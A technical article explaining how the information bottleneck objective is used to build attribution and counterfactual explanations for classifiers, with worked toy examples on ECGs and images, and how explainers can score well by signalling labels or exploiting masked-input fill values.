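# The information bottleneck as an objective for explaining model predictions

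## Attribution, counterfactuals and the information bottleneck

An explanation of a prediction is an account of why a trained model gave a particular output for a particular input. People need such explanations for neural networks because the outputs depend on too many numerical parameters, sometimes millions, for anyone to follow. A common approach is to use part of the input as the explanation, keeping whatever predicts the output and dropping the rest. The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in *The information bottleneck method* (1999) as a way of compressing signals, expresses this trade-off as a formula. Researchers have since used it to find the parts of an input behind a prediction and to work out how the input would have to change to change the prediction.

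### One heartbeat, two explanations

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a list of voltages. In one dataset that Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) use in *TIMEX++*, each trace has 360 of them. Suppose a classifier labels one trace "abnormal". A feature attribution marks the parts of the trace on which that output rests. Liu and colleagues write the trace as a matrix X, with a row for each time step and a column for each channel, and pair it with a mask M of the same shape that holds only zeros and ones. The explanation is then

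X' = X ⊙ M

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so that a one keeps a value and a zero erases it. A mask with ones over the tall central spike and zeros elsewhere amounts to the claim that the spike alone was enough for "abnormal". Nobody can try every mask, since 360 entries allow 2^360 of them. Liu and colleagues instead train a network that outputs a probability for each entry, and they draw the mask from those probabilities.

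A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that the model classifies differently. The standard illustration comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*: a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000, and the explanation is that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. They look for the "closest possible world" in which the decision changes, which they turn into a search for an input X'' that minimises

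λ (f(X'') − Y'')² + d(X, X'')

f is the model, Y'' is the desired output, and d measures the distance between the new input and the old one. The search raises λ until the output is close enough to Y''. For d, Wachter and colleagues suggest summing the absolute changes in the features, each divided by how much that feature normally varies. This tends to leave most features unchanged, so the list of changes is short and easier to read.

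*Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification* (Delaney, Greene and Keane, 2020) explains an ECG classifier's predictions with both an attribution map and a counterfactual. The map colours the stretches of the trace that mattered most to the classifier, and the opening stretch mattered most for both classes. The counterfactual sets a normal beat beside an altered one that the classifier labels a heart attack. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026), a review of counterfactuals for time series, describes a change in the other direction, in which a heart-rate trace classified "at risk" would have been classified as normal if one spike had been slightly lower. It also warns that neighbouring values in a series depend on each other, so an edit that inserts an abrupt peak may change the label without producing a believable ECG.

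Counterfactuals can be much shorter than attributions. On 12-lead ECGs, *UniCoMTE* (2025) compares its counterfactuals, which change two to four segments of individual leads, with the thousands of point-by-point scores from the attribution methods SHAP and LIME. But a single counterfactual covers only some of what a decision depends on. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* that attribution highlights features without checking that altering them would change the decision.

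### Measuring information in bits

Saying how much part of an input "predicts" an output requires a unit of measurement. A toy example is a heartbeat with three features. The central spike is wide or narrow, the baseline drifts up or down, and the heart rate is fast or slow, with each value occurring half the time. Drift is independent of the other two features. Three out of four beats are either wide and fast or narrow and slow. The model outputs "abnormal" exactly when the spike is wide, regardless of drift or rate.

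Entropy measures uncertainty:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The model's two possible outputs are equally likely across beats, so the output Y has an entropy of 1 bit. The whole beat X has an entropy of 2.81 bits, slightly under 3 because width partly predicts rate.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution q is from a distribution p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y) / q(y)]

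The Kullback–Leibler divergence of one probability distribution from another is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Before seeing anything, an observer gives "abnormal" a probability of 1/2. After learning that the rate is fast, the observer should raise that to 3/4. The divergence of the new belief from the old is 0.75 × log₂ 1.5 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.5, or about 0.19 bits.

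Mutual information, I(A;B), is the average of that shift over everything A might turn out to be:

I(A;B) = average over a of KL(p(b|a) ‖ p(b)) = H(B) − H(B|A)

where H(B|A) is the entropy left in B once A is known. A slow rate moves the observer just as far as a fast one, so rate carries 0.19 bits about the output. Width carries the full 1 bit, and drift carries none.

### The bottleneck objective

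Tishby and colleagues began from a gap in the theory of compression. A transcript of speech takes up far less room than the sound wave and loses nothing about the words, but it does lose the speaker's voice, and whether that matters depends on the use. Their answer was to name a second variable Y and call information in X relevant to the extent that it is information about Y. Applied to explanations, the rule is to choose the X' that maximises

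I(X';Y) − β I(X;X')

The first term rewards an explanation for predicting the output (informativeness). The second penalizes each bit of the input that the explanation keeps (compactness), and β is the penalty per bit.

Papers differ in which term they multiply by the trade-off weight β. Tishby and colleagues put it on the informativeness term, so a larger β favors keeping more information. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) traces the switch to Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), whose *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* puts β on the compactness term. One convention's β is the reciprocal of the other's. Liu and colleagues call the trade-off weight α, and Zheng and colleagues put α on informativeness in their introduction and on compactness later.

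The toy heartbeat shows what the price does. If the same mask applies to every beat, X fully determines X'. The identity I(X;X') = H(X') − H(X'|X), which *The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016) uses, then reduces the cost to the entropy of whatever the mask keeps. Five of the eight possible masks score as follows:

| The mask keeps | I(X';Y) | I(X;X') | Score at β = 0 | Score at β = 0.5 | Score at β = 1.5 |
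|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| width | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| rate | 0.19 | 1 | 0.19 | −0.31 | −1.31 |
| drift | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| everything | 1 | 2.81 | 1 | −0.41 | −3.22 |

When the penalty on retained information is zero, keeping the whole beat scores the same as keeping only the width, so the explanation can be the entire input. With a penalty between 0 and 1, keeping only the width scores best. Above 1, the best explanation is empty.

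That upper limit also holds beyond the toy example. Since X' comes from X, it cannot carry more information about Y than X does. This is the data processing inequality, which *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) identifies as the source of the trade-off. The same inequality gives I(X';Y) ≤ I(X;X'), so the score can never exceed (1 − β) I(X;X'). When β is at least 1, no explanation can therefore score higher than one that keeps no information about X.

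### Two bounds that make it computable

For real data, neither term can be computed exactly in practice. Computing I(X;X') requires p(x'), the frequency of each possible explanation across all inputs. Computing I(X';Y) requires p(y|x'), the distribution of outputs across all the inputs that share an explanation. Both require summing over the entire input space, which contains about 10^108 possible inputs even for a 360-point trace with only two voltage levels per point. Alemi and colleagues name two exceptions, variables that are all discrete (workable when the values are few) and variables that are jointly Gaussian, but images and heartbeats fit neither. Liu and colleagues describe a further difficulty with continuous data. A mask that keeps one real-valued measurement unaltered makes I(X;X') infinite, because an exact real number holds unlimited bits. Adding noise to the kept value makes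 I(X;X') finite.

Alemi and colleagues replace each unknown distribution with one that is easy to evaluate. Because a KL divergence is never negative, they know whether the error from each replacement is an overestimate or an underestimate.

For informativeness, the stand-in is a predictor q(y|x'), typically a neural network that guesses the output from the compressed input:

I(X';Y) ≥ H(Y) + average of log q(y|x')

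H(Y) does not depend on the explanation, so it drops out of the optimisation, leaving the negative cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is the usual loss for training classifiers. A better predictor gives a tighter bound. In the toy case, a predictor that receives the width but assigns the right output a probability of only 0.9 gives an estimate of 0.85 bits for the width instead of 1.

For compactness, the stand-in is a fixed distribution r(x'), the prior, chosen before looking at any particular input:

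I(X;X') ≤ average over x of KL(p(x'|x) ‖ r(x'))

The bound assigns few bits to an explanation that looks much the same whatever the input was, and many bits to one that the input pushes far from the prior. A badly chosen prior makes the bound too high. For example, spike width counts as 1 bit under a prior that gives wide and narrow spikes equal probability, but as 1.74 bits under a prior that gives narrow spikes a probability of 0.9.

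Together the bounds give a loss to minimise:

average of [ −log q(y|x') + β KL(p(x'|x) ‖ r(x')) ]

In Alemi and colleagues' version, a network takes x as input and outputs the mean and covariance of a Gaussian. The compressed representation is a random draw from that Gaussian, and r is a standard Gaussian. They generate the randomness separately and feed it in, so ordinary gradient descent can train the whole system.

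They tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Y was the true digit and the bottleneck was a layer inside the classifier, so the experiment concerns the trade-off rather than explanations as such. With β near zero, the layer became almost deterministic and the network overfitted. At β = 0.001 it misclassified 1.13% of test images, against 1.38% for an ordinary network. Once β passed roughly 0.01, the error rose sharply because the layer transmitted less than the log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits needed to distinguish ten digits. Under the exact objective, this collapse happens only when β reaches 1. The bounds overestimate the information the layer keeps about the input and underestimate the information it keeps about the digit. This makes the collapse happen at a lower β, which may account for at least some of the difference.

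Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) found the same two extremes when they used the bottleneck to explain image classifiers in *Restricting the Flow*. A small β let more bits through. A β that was too large discarded everything, leaving a uniform map and a probability of 0 for the correct class. Their compactness term sums the penalty over every value in a network layer, so they set β relative to the number of values. The same β can therefore restrict information mildly in one paper and far too much in another.

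Applying these bounds to an existing model requires choosing what to use as q. A newly trained predictor can reach a trivial solution by learning to read a code hidden in the choice of which parts of the input to keep. Zheng and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues before them, instead use the original model and measure label consistency, the agreement between its outputs on the full input and on the explanation. However, the original model may respond unreliably to an input with parts missing.

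### What the explanation has to be true to

The objective does not specify what Y is. Y can be the correct diagnosis, in which case the bottleneck selects the part of the trace that indicates illness, or it can be the model's output, f(X). Liu and colleagues choose the output and call this "model explainability, rather than task explainability". The two choices give different explanations when the model is wrong, or right for a bad reason. Suppose a classifier has learned that traces from one hospital's machine, which has a drifting baseline, tend to come from sick patients. A correct explanation of that classifier marks the baseline, even though this would look like a mistake to a cardiologist.

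In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. They worry that a judge who sees a persuasive explanation for a prediction of reoffending could mistake it for the model's reasoning. They also imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would get better at spotting errors but learn nothing about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human ratings nor human-labelled answers can measure faithfulness.

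Liu and colleagues score their ECG masks against the QRS interval, the part of the trace where arrhythmias can be detected. A high score shows that the masks agree with cardiology, but it is evidence about the model only to the extent that the model also relies on that interval. Schulz and colleagues describe the converse case, in which the attribution map for a photograph of a locomotive highlights the tracks. They note that the map may be inaccurate, or the network may really use the tracks.

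No one can settle such a case by inspecting the model's reasoning directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes this point about language models, noting that researchers rely on proxy tests that make different assumptions and can give different verdicts across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

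When Y is f(X), the bottleneck objective depends on the model only through the statistical relationship between its inputs and outputs. In the toy heartbeat example, rate carries 0.19 bits about the output, even though the model doesn't use rate to compute it. If rate and width agreed on every beat, a mask that kept only rate would retain the full bit about the output and as much information about the input as a mask that kept only width, so the objective would score the two masks equally.

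## How an explainer can satisfy the objective without explaining

In the heartbeat example, each mask kept the same features on every beat. Explainers usually choose a new mask for each input, since the features behind one prediction may be irrelevant to the next. This gives an explainer another way to predict the output. It can work out the label itself and encode it in its choice of mask, even if the features it keeps had no influence on the model. Huang, Shirani and Luo (2023), in *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, call this signalling.

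### Three features and two corners

In a simple example, an image has five pixels. Three are features, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The other two are corners, A and B, which are always 1. The model outputs the majority value of the features and ignores the corners. The mask marks each dropped pixel as hidden, which distinguishes it from a 0.

An explainer that reveals all three features transmits 3 bits, one per feature. The features determine the output, which has an entropy of 1 bit, so the score is 1 − 3β.

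A signalling explainer keeps only corner A when the output is 0 and only corner B when the output is 1. The resulting picture has two equally likely versions, so it carries 1 bit of information, and it fully determines the output. Its score is 1 − β, which is higher at every positive β, even though the picture shows only a white corner that the model never used.

The explainer can use fewer bits and still show the features that mattered. Two features with the same value decide the vote, so it can reveal just those two, picking a pair at random when all three agree. This gives six equally likely pictures, or 2.58 bits, of which 0.40 come from the random choice and carry no information about the image. The picture therefore conveys 2.19 bits about the image, still more than twice as many as the signal.

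| The mask keeps | I(X';Y) | I(X;X') | Score | Score at β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one fixed feature | 0.19 | 1 | 0.19 − β | −0.21 |
| all three features | 1 | 3 | 1 − 3β | −0.20 |
| two features that agree | 1 | 2.19 | 1 − 2.19β | 0.12 |
| corner A or corner B | 1 | 1 | 1 − β | 0.60 |

Once β passes 1/3, revealing all three features scores worse than revealing nothing. The signal stays above zero until β reaches 1.

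### A published example that comes out the other way

Liu and colleagues illustrate signalling with a time series whose values are independently −1 or 1 with equal probability. The output Y is 1 if the nth value is positive and 0 otherwise. They compare the obvious explanation, the nth value, with an explainer that keeps the largest value in the series when Y is 0 and the smallest when Y is 1. In a long series the largest value is almost certain to be 1 and the smallest −1, so the kept value reveals the output. They put I(X;X') at about 1 bit and conclude that this explainer is optimal as the series grows.

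However, that figure ignores the position of the kept value. The paper defines the explanation as X ⊙ M, a full-length series with zeros everywhere except at one position, so the position is visible too. If the explainer picks at random among the tied values, seeing a 1 at position 40 reveals both that Y is 0 and that the 40th value is 1, for a total of 2 bits. If the explainer always takes the first of the tied values, the explanation also reveals that the earlier values (apart from the nth) were all of the opposite sign, and the total is 3 bits. Keeping the nth value reveals exactly 1 bit in either case, so the honest explanation scores better.

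If the position didn't count, the two explainers would tie. Signalling can at most tie when a single fair binary feature decides the output, because keeping that feature already achieves the maximum score of 1 − β. It can do better in the majority example because no single feature determines the majority.

### Why a copy of the label is optimal

If the input determines the output, anything an explanation reveals about the output is also something it reveals about the input. The cost therefore splits in two:

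I(X;X') = I(X';Y) + I(X;X'|Y)

The last term is what the explanation reveals about the input to someone who already knows the output. Putting this into the objective gives

score = (1 − β) I(X';Y) − β I(X;X'|Y)

The first part can't exceed (1 − β) H(Y), and the second part can only lower the score. A bare copy of the label reaches this maximum. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) proves that such a copy, or any one-to-one recoding of it, is optimal for every β from 0 to 1. "Corner A for 0, corner B for 1" is one such recoding.

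For β strictly between 0 and 1, the formula also implies that every explanation that reaches the ceiling must have I(X;X'|Y) = 0, so it reveals nothing about the input except the label. Someone who asks for an explanation already has the label and wants to know more about the input, but the objective penalizes all such additional information. In the majority example, revealing all three features gives the reader 2 bits beyond the label, and revealing an agreeing pair gives 1.19. Their values of I(X;X') exceed the signal's by exactly these amounts.

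The problem remains if the objective caps the number of bits instead of penalizing each one. Kolchinsky and colleagues construct a summary that copies the label with some probability and is otherwise blank. By varying that probability, they make the summary as informative about the label as any summary can be at each cap up to H(Y). They acknowledge that a useful summary may do equally well, but the objective would give both the same score.

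In their experiment on handwritten digits, an optimiser found this solution. The bottleneck was a hidden layer with two noisy units, and Y was the true digit. When β was zero, the layer's activity formed spread-out clusters that retained irrelevant detail about the images. Once β was positive, the activity shrank into ten compact clusters, one per digit. At about β = 0.45, these collapsed into a single cluster. In theory the collapse should happen at β = 1, and they attribute the gap to practical details of the optimisation. The layer could form any code, whereas a mask can only show or hide parts of the input.

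The same restriction matters for Huang and colleagues' theorem about graph neural networks, which classify objects such as molecules from their atoms and bonds. An explanation here is a subgraph, such as the chemical group that makes a molecule mutagenic. The theorem covers any task in which the label, or a function with the same possible values, captures all the graph's information about Y. For such tasks, some optimal explanation depends on the graph only through that label or function.

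The proof takes any optimal explainer and replaces each graph's explanation with one drawn at random from the explanations that the explainer gives to graphs with the same label. The replacement predicts the label just as well and cannot carry more information about the graph than the original did, so the new explainer is also optimal.

But the proof does not ensure that the replacement is part of the graph. A molecule that is mutagenic because of an NH₂ group could be given an NO₂ group from another molecule as its explanation, even though Huang and colleagues define an explanation as a subgraph of the input. They show that the objective does not tie the explanation to the particular input. A real mask can satisfy the objective this way only if the input contains suitable parts to keep, as the image with two constant corners does.

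### When the output is a probability

Most classifiers output probabilities, and an explainer can treat Y as a random draw from them. The explainer receives only the input, so its mask cannot encode the sampled label. Kolchinsky and colleagues note that if every label has some probability on every input, different values of β select different trade-offs. But the improvement is small for a confident model. If the output is within ε of deterministic, the trivial summaries fall short of the optimum by on the order of −ε log ε, which goes to zero with ε.

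For a less confident model, the smallest summary that keeps everything relevant is the list of output probabilities. Huang and colleagues' replacement argument still works if the replacement is drawn from inputs with the same probabilities rather than the same label. So an optimal explanation doesn't have to reveal anything about the input beyond the model's output.

A sufficient summary must sometimes keep a great deal of the input. Huang and colleagues give an example with two fair binary features, where Y equals the first with probability p and the second otherwise. They show that no yes-or-no summary of the input is sufficient. Unless p is exactly 1/2, the four possible inputs give four different probabilities for Y, so the output probability identifies the whole input.

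A mask can encode a list of probabilities in its pattern of kept features. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that an explainer can give each list its own mask, as long as there are enough masks. A 784-pixel image has 307,721 masks that keep at most two pixels, so these masks can distinguish that many lists.

### Bits are a poor measure of size

The compactness term also has a problem, which Liu and colleagues illustrate with another time series. The first n − 1 values are fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1. The nth value is the sum of those flips, plus one more flip and some Gaussian noise. The output is 1 when the nth value exceeds n/2. The nth value alone therefore determines the output, but because it is continuous, its I(X;X') is infinite, and any positive β gives it a score of minus infinity. Liu and colleagues conclude that the objective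 instead selects the n − 1 coin flips, a much longer explanation.

The objective does reject the nth value, but whether it selects all the flips depends on β. It penalizes the flips for n − 1 bits, and they provide at most 1 bit about the output, so an empty explanation scores higher once β exceeds 1/(n − 1). With n = 2, the single flip provides only about 0.09 bits about the output, so an empty explanation scores higher even at β = 0.1.

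Counting kept features, instead of bits, makes the nth value cheap again. It also makes some kinds of signalling cheaper, as an example from Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning*, illustrates. Two independent binary features add up to the label, and the explainer uses these masks:

| Input | What the mask shows | Label |
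|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | first feature is 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | second feature is 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | second feature is 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | nothing | 0 |

Predicting a sum should require both features. Here the masks show three of the eight values, a reduction of 62.5%, yet each masked input corresponds to exactly one original input. The four masked inputs are equally likely, so they carry 2 bits, the same as the full input. A penalty for each feature shown would count this as a large reduction.

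### Signalling in trained explainers

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced L2X, an explainer that became a test case for signalling. L2X keeps a fixed number of features, k, chosen to maximise the mutual information between those features and Y, where Y follows the model's output probabilities. To estimate that information, L2X trains a new predictor jointly with the selector, the network that chooses the features. The predictor receives the input with zeros in place of the dropped features.

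A code can develop because the selector and predictor are trained together. The selector receives the whole input, so it can determine the answer. If it begins to select one pixel for threes and another for eights, the predictor can lower its error by learning that association, and training then reinforces the selector's pattern. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) notes that L2X has its information-theoretic meaning only if the predictor matches the true distribution of Y given the kept values. A predictor that has learned the code no longer matches that distribution.

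Jethani and colleagues prove that this strategy is optimal for a family of jointly trained explainers. If the input determines the label, there are no more classes than features, and the objective penalizes each extra feature, then the optimal explainer keeps at most one feature per input. For images of ten digits with 784 pixels each, the explainer needs to keep only one pixel per image.

They then trained L2X on handwritten digits and let it keep one pixel per image. Its predictor identified 96.0% of the digits, compared with 97.8% for a network that saw the full images. To measure how well the kept pixels predicted the digit without the code, they trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on images in which they hid each pixel with probability one half. The pattern of hidden pixels was therefore unrelated to the digit, so EVAL-X had no code to learn. Given the pixels L2X chose, EVAL-X identified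 11.4% of the digits, close to chance.

Jethani and colleagues' explainer, REAL-X, uses the same idea during training. Its predictor is trained only on randomly masked inputs, and its selector then has to find features that this predictor can use. In the majority example, random masking gives the predictor no basis for associating either corner with an output. Given only corner A, its best prediction is 50% for each value, so the estimated informativeness of the signal falls from 1 bit to 0 while the penalty remains.

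They also compared INVASE, another jointly trained explainer, and BASE-X, which uses REAL-X's optimisation procedure but trains the selector and predictor together.

| Explainer | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The comparison between BASE-X and REAL-X is the most informative, because it points to joint training as the cause of the drop. L2X's 11.4% is harder to interpret, because EVAL-X was trained on images with about half their pixels visible, and practically none with only one. On synthetic data with 11 features, Jethani and colleagues could train a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible subsets, and EVAL-X's results were slightly lower than those models' but in much the same order. That check is infeasible with 784 pixels. Still, the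 brightness of one pixel cannot plausibly identify 96% of digits, so most of L2X's accuracy must have come from its choice of pixel.

Signalling can also hide a feature that matters. In the synthetic data, the sign of an eleventh feature determined which of two groups of features produced the label. A jointly trained explainer can leave this feature out, because the group it selects already indicates to the predictor which rule applies. L2X selected the eleventh feature in 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset, while REAL-X always selected it. Jethani and colleagues suggest a medical parallel, in which a blood test for heart damage may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts a patient's risk of dying. An explanation that displayed only the scan would omit the test that made the scan relevant.

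On one synthetic dataset, however, irrelevant features made up 10.7% of REAL-X's selections, compared with 1.3% of INVASE's. In a test of plausibility on chest X-rays, two radiologists ranked the four explainers by whether the visible regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and BASE-X was next at 2.29. In these experiments Y was the label in the data, so the explanations concern the task rather than an existing classifier. Jethani and colleagues say that the method can use a trained model's output instead.

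Oosterhuis and colleagues accept that REAL-X is an improvement but say that it does not solve the underlying problem. They require the probability of choosing a mask to depend only on the values the mask shows, because otherwise the choice can leak information about the label or the hidden features. REAL-X's selector sees the whole input, so it is not guaranteed to meet this condition.

The condition is so strict that, in the majority example, even the mask that reveals two agreeing features fails it. If the mask shows two 1s, the hidden feature is 0 with probability 3/4, because an image with three 1s would produce this particular pair only a third of the time. The leak does not affect the label, which the two 1s already determine, but it reveals information about a feature the mask is supposed to hide.

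The paper's own method, SUWR, meets the condition by revealing features in steps. Each choice uses only the values already revealed, and revealed features stay visible. Applied to the majority vote, it could reveal the first two features, stop if they agree, and otherwise reveal the third. This uses 2.5 bits on average and leaks nothing. But its score of 1 − 2.5β is below the signal's 1 − β, so the objective alone would still favour the signal, and the guarantee comes from restricting which explainers are allowed.

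### Letting the original model label the explanation

If the aim is to explain an existing model f, a simpler repair is to use f itself as the predictor. Huang and colleagues replace I(X';Y) with the cross-entropy between Y and f(X'), the model's output on the explanation. Since f has finished training, it cannot learn the selector's code.

This is the same lower bound on informativeness as before, with q fixed to f. A trainable q makes the bound tighter, which is normally an advantage but causes the problem here, because signalling gets full credit under the true mutual information and therefore under a tight bound too. Fixing q makes the bound loose for codes that f cannot decode. In the majority example, f accepts only 0s and 1s, so the hidden pixels need replacement values. If these are 0s, f receives three 0s as its features whether the mask keeps corner A or corner B, and it outputs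 0 both times. This output matches f's original output on only half of the images.

*Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2024) says graph explainers typically estimate the label's probability by running the original model on the subgraph. According to Huang and colleagues, earlier work justified this as a computational shortcut, whereas they present it as a defence against signalling. Their experiments measure how well explainers recover known subgraphs, which does not test that defence directly, and the method they use was designed mainly to fix other problems.

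The choice of Y also matters. Huang and colleagues compare f(X') with the correct label. When the model has misclassified a graph, this rewards the explainer for finding a subgraph that the model classifies correctly, which does not explain the model's mistake. Liu and colleagues avoid this by using label consistency, which compares f(X') with f(X).

The protection lasts only while f stays fixed. Liu and colleagues object to an earlier explainer, TIMEX, because it fine-tunes a copy of the classifier on masked inputs, and the copy can learn to detect a signal. Keeping f fixed creates a different problem, because f must then classify inputs that consist mostly of fill values, which replace the dropped features. In the majority example, if the fill values are zeros, f outputs 0 when the mask keeps nothing, so an empty explanation is perfectly label-consistent for every image whose output is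 0.

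## Why the model's output on a masked input can mislead

Most classifiers accept only complete inputs. If an ECG classifier takes 360 voltages and a mask keeps 20 of them, the explainer has to fill in the other 340. The resulting input is usually out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. The model still outputs a label, but that label may depend more on the filled-in values, or on the edges where they meet the kept values, than on the kept values.

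Training a new predictor on masked inputs would make them familiar, but it would bring back the risk of signalling.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes an image classifier that detects brain tumours. The classifier correctly labelled a full scan "tumor", but its output changed to "healthy" when the researchers blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, even though the tumour was still visible. Blacking out patches consistently pushed predictions towards "healthy", even when the researchers spared the central patches most likely to contain the tumour. A method that measures importance by blacking out patches would therefore attribute the "tumor" diagnosis to irrelevant tissue.

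### One mask, two labels

Suppose a model receives five voltages and outputs "abnormal" when the highest exceeds the average of the other four by more than 5. Across the dataset, the average voltage at every position is 2. The mask keeps only the third voltage.

| Input | Voltages | Tallest minus average of the rest | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| trace 1, complete | 2, 2, 6, 2, 2 | 4 | normal |
| trace 1, masked, filled with zeros | 0, 0, 6, 0, 0 | 6 | abnormal |
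| trace 1, masked, filled with means | 2, 2, 6, 2, 2 | 4 | normal |
| trace 2, complete | 2, 9, 6, 2, 2 | 6 | abnormal |
| trace 2, masked, filled with zeros | 0, 0, 6, 0, 0 | 6 | abnormal |

For trace 1, the same mask fails the label-consistency test when hidden values are replaced with zeros and passes when they are replaced with means. Zeros cause a different problem for trace 2. The 9 made the trace abnormal, but a mask that hides the 9 and keeps the 6 still gets the right label, because the 6 stands out more among zeros than it did in the full trace. Checking only the label gives an optimiser no basis for preferring the mask that keeps the 9.

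### What each fill assumes

Filling the masked parts of an input with zeros can add information as well as remove it. In an ECG, a run of zeros is a flat line, which is a medical finding. In an image, zeros are usually black, and a black patch with sharp edges is a visible object. An optimiser can use those edges to create shapes or contrasts that the original input lacked.

Filling masked features with their means assumes that the means are uninformative. But a feature that is always 0 or 1 may have a mean of 0.5, which never occurs in the data. The means can also form a pattern together, as when all the heartbeats in a dataset are aligned at the spike and their average looks like a typical beat. The model may then output "normal" from the fill alone, so the optimiser can keep almost none of the original input.

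Gaussian noise at least varies. The usual recipe for time series is

X̃ = M ⊙ X + (1 − M) ⊙ b

where b is a random draw for each time step and channel, with the mean and variance that the dataset has there. Liu and colleagues say that this padding reduces the out-of-distribution problem without removing it. One reason is that the draws are independent, while neighbouring values in a real series are not. If neighbours have a correlation of 0.99, a typical step between them is 0.14 standard deviations. Independent noise makes steps of 1.4 standard deviations, ten times as large. A classifier that associates jagged traces with an irregular heartbeat may respond to the padding, so the optimiser can get that label by leaving more padding in.

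The output also changes from one noise draw to the next, so a single draw is weak evidence. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, average the model's output over many draws. Their method is meant to improve on Integrated Gradients, which computes attributions by adding up the model's gradients along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the input. In a two-dimensional test, they moved a small bump in the model's output around a circle and recorded the attribution at a fixed point far from the bump. The Integrated Gradients attribution changed substantially when the bump crossed the line. Their method, which starts with broad noise and gradually narrows it around the input, showed the same effect more weakly. But for images, it still draws noise independently for each pixel, so the averages include many inputs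 that look nothing like photographs.

Blurring leaves colours and large shapes mostly intact, so it hides the important information only if that information is in the fine detail. Murphy and Shrestha use a blurred image as the baseline when they test attributions by removing and restoring pixels. If a model recognises ships by the blue water around them, the blurred fill still supplies the blue, so a mask can omit the water without changing the label. The compactness term then favours leaving out the feature the model relied on.

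Samples from a generative model are the most principled fill. The generator proposes likely values for the missing features given the kept ones, and the explainer averages the model's outputs over those proposals:

average of f(x̃), with x̃ drawn from p(x̃ | kept values)

With a perfect generator, this removes the edges and unrealistic values. It also gives no credit for the corner signal in the majority example, because a white corner provides no information about the three features, so the generator would fill them at random.

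But a generator can restore the features that the mask removed. In the toy heartbeat, the model uses only the width of the spike, and three out of four fast beats are wide. If the mask keeps only a fast heart rate, the generator fills in a wide spike 75% of the time, and the model outputs "abnormal" equally often. Heart rate then appears to support the prediction even though the model ignores it. Real generators also introduce errors. Liu and colleagues train a network to produce realistic inputs from padded ones. Zheng and colleagues claim that a penalty on distance from the training data eliminates the problem, but a penalty with a finite weight only guarantees a compromise between that distance and the rest of the objective.

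### Removing features and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how much replacing pixels can reduce a model's accuracy. ResNet-50, an image classifier, was right on 76.68% of test images from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average value for each colour channel reduced its accuracy to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on images with the same proportion of pixels replaced reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still there, but the original network could not use it because the images were so unlike its training data.

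Hooker and colleagues turned this comparison into ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a test of attribution methods. ROAR replaces the pixels that a method ranks highest, in both the training and test images, and trains new networks on the modified training images. The more accuracy falls on the modified test images, the better the ranking. They trained five networks for each combination of method and proportion of pixels removed, from 10% to 90%.

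Three common methods (raw gradients, Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients) all seemed to find important pixels without retraining, but with retraining they did worse than choosing pixels at random. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine 15 noisy estimates, did much better than random. The damage done by the fill may therefore explain much of the apparent success of the first three methods.

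Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining has a drawback, because the network being tested is no longer the one that produced the explanations. They argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a pixel can be informative about the correct label even if the original model didn't use it. Removing a feature that the original model did use may also leave accuracy unchanged until every redundant copy of that feature is gone. If spike width and heart rate always agreed, removing width would not reduce a retrained model's accuracy, even if the original model used only width.

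A retrained network can also learn to classify images from the shape of the mask, because the attribution method determines which pixels are removed from each training image. If the method correctly marks every pixel of a bird, ROAR replaces those pixels with grey, and the new network can learn to recognise the bird's outline. Accuracy then stays high, so a good attribution gets a poor score.

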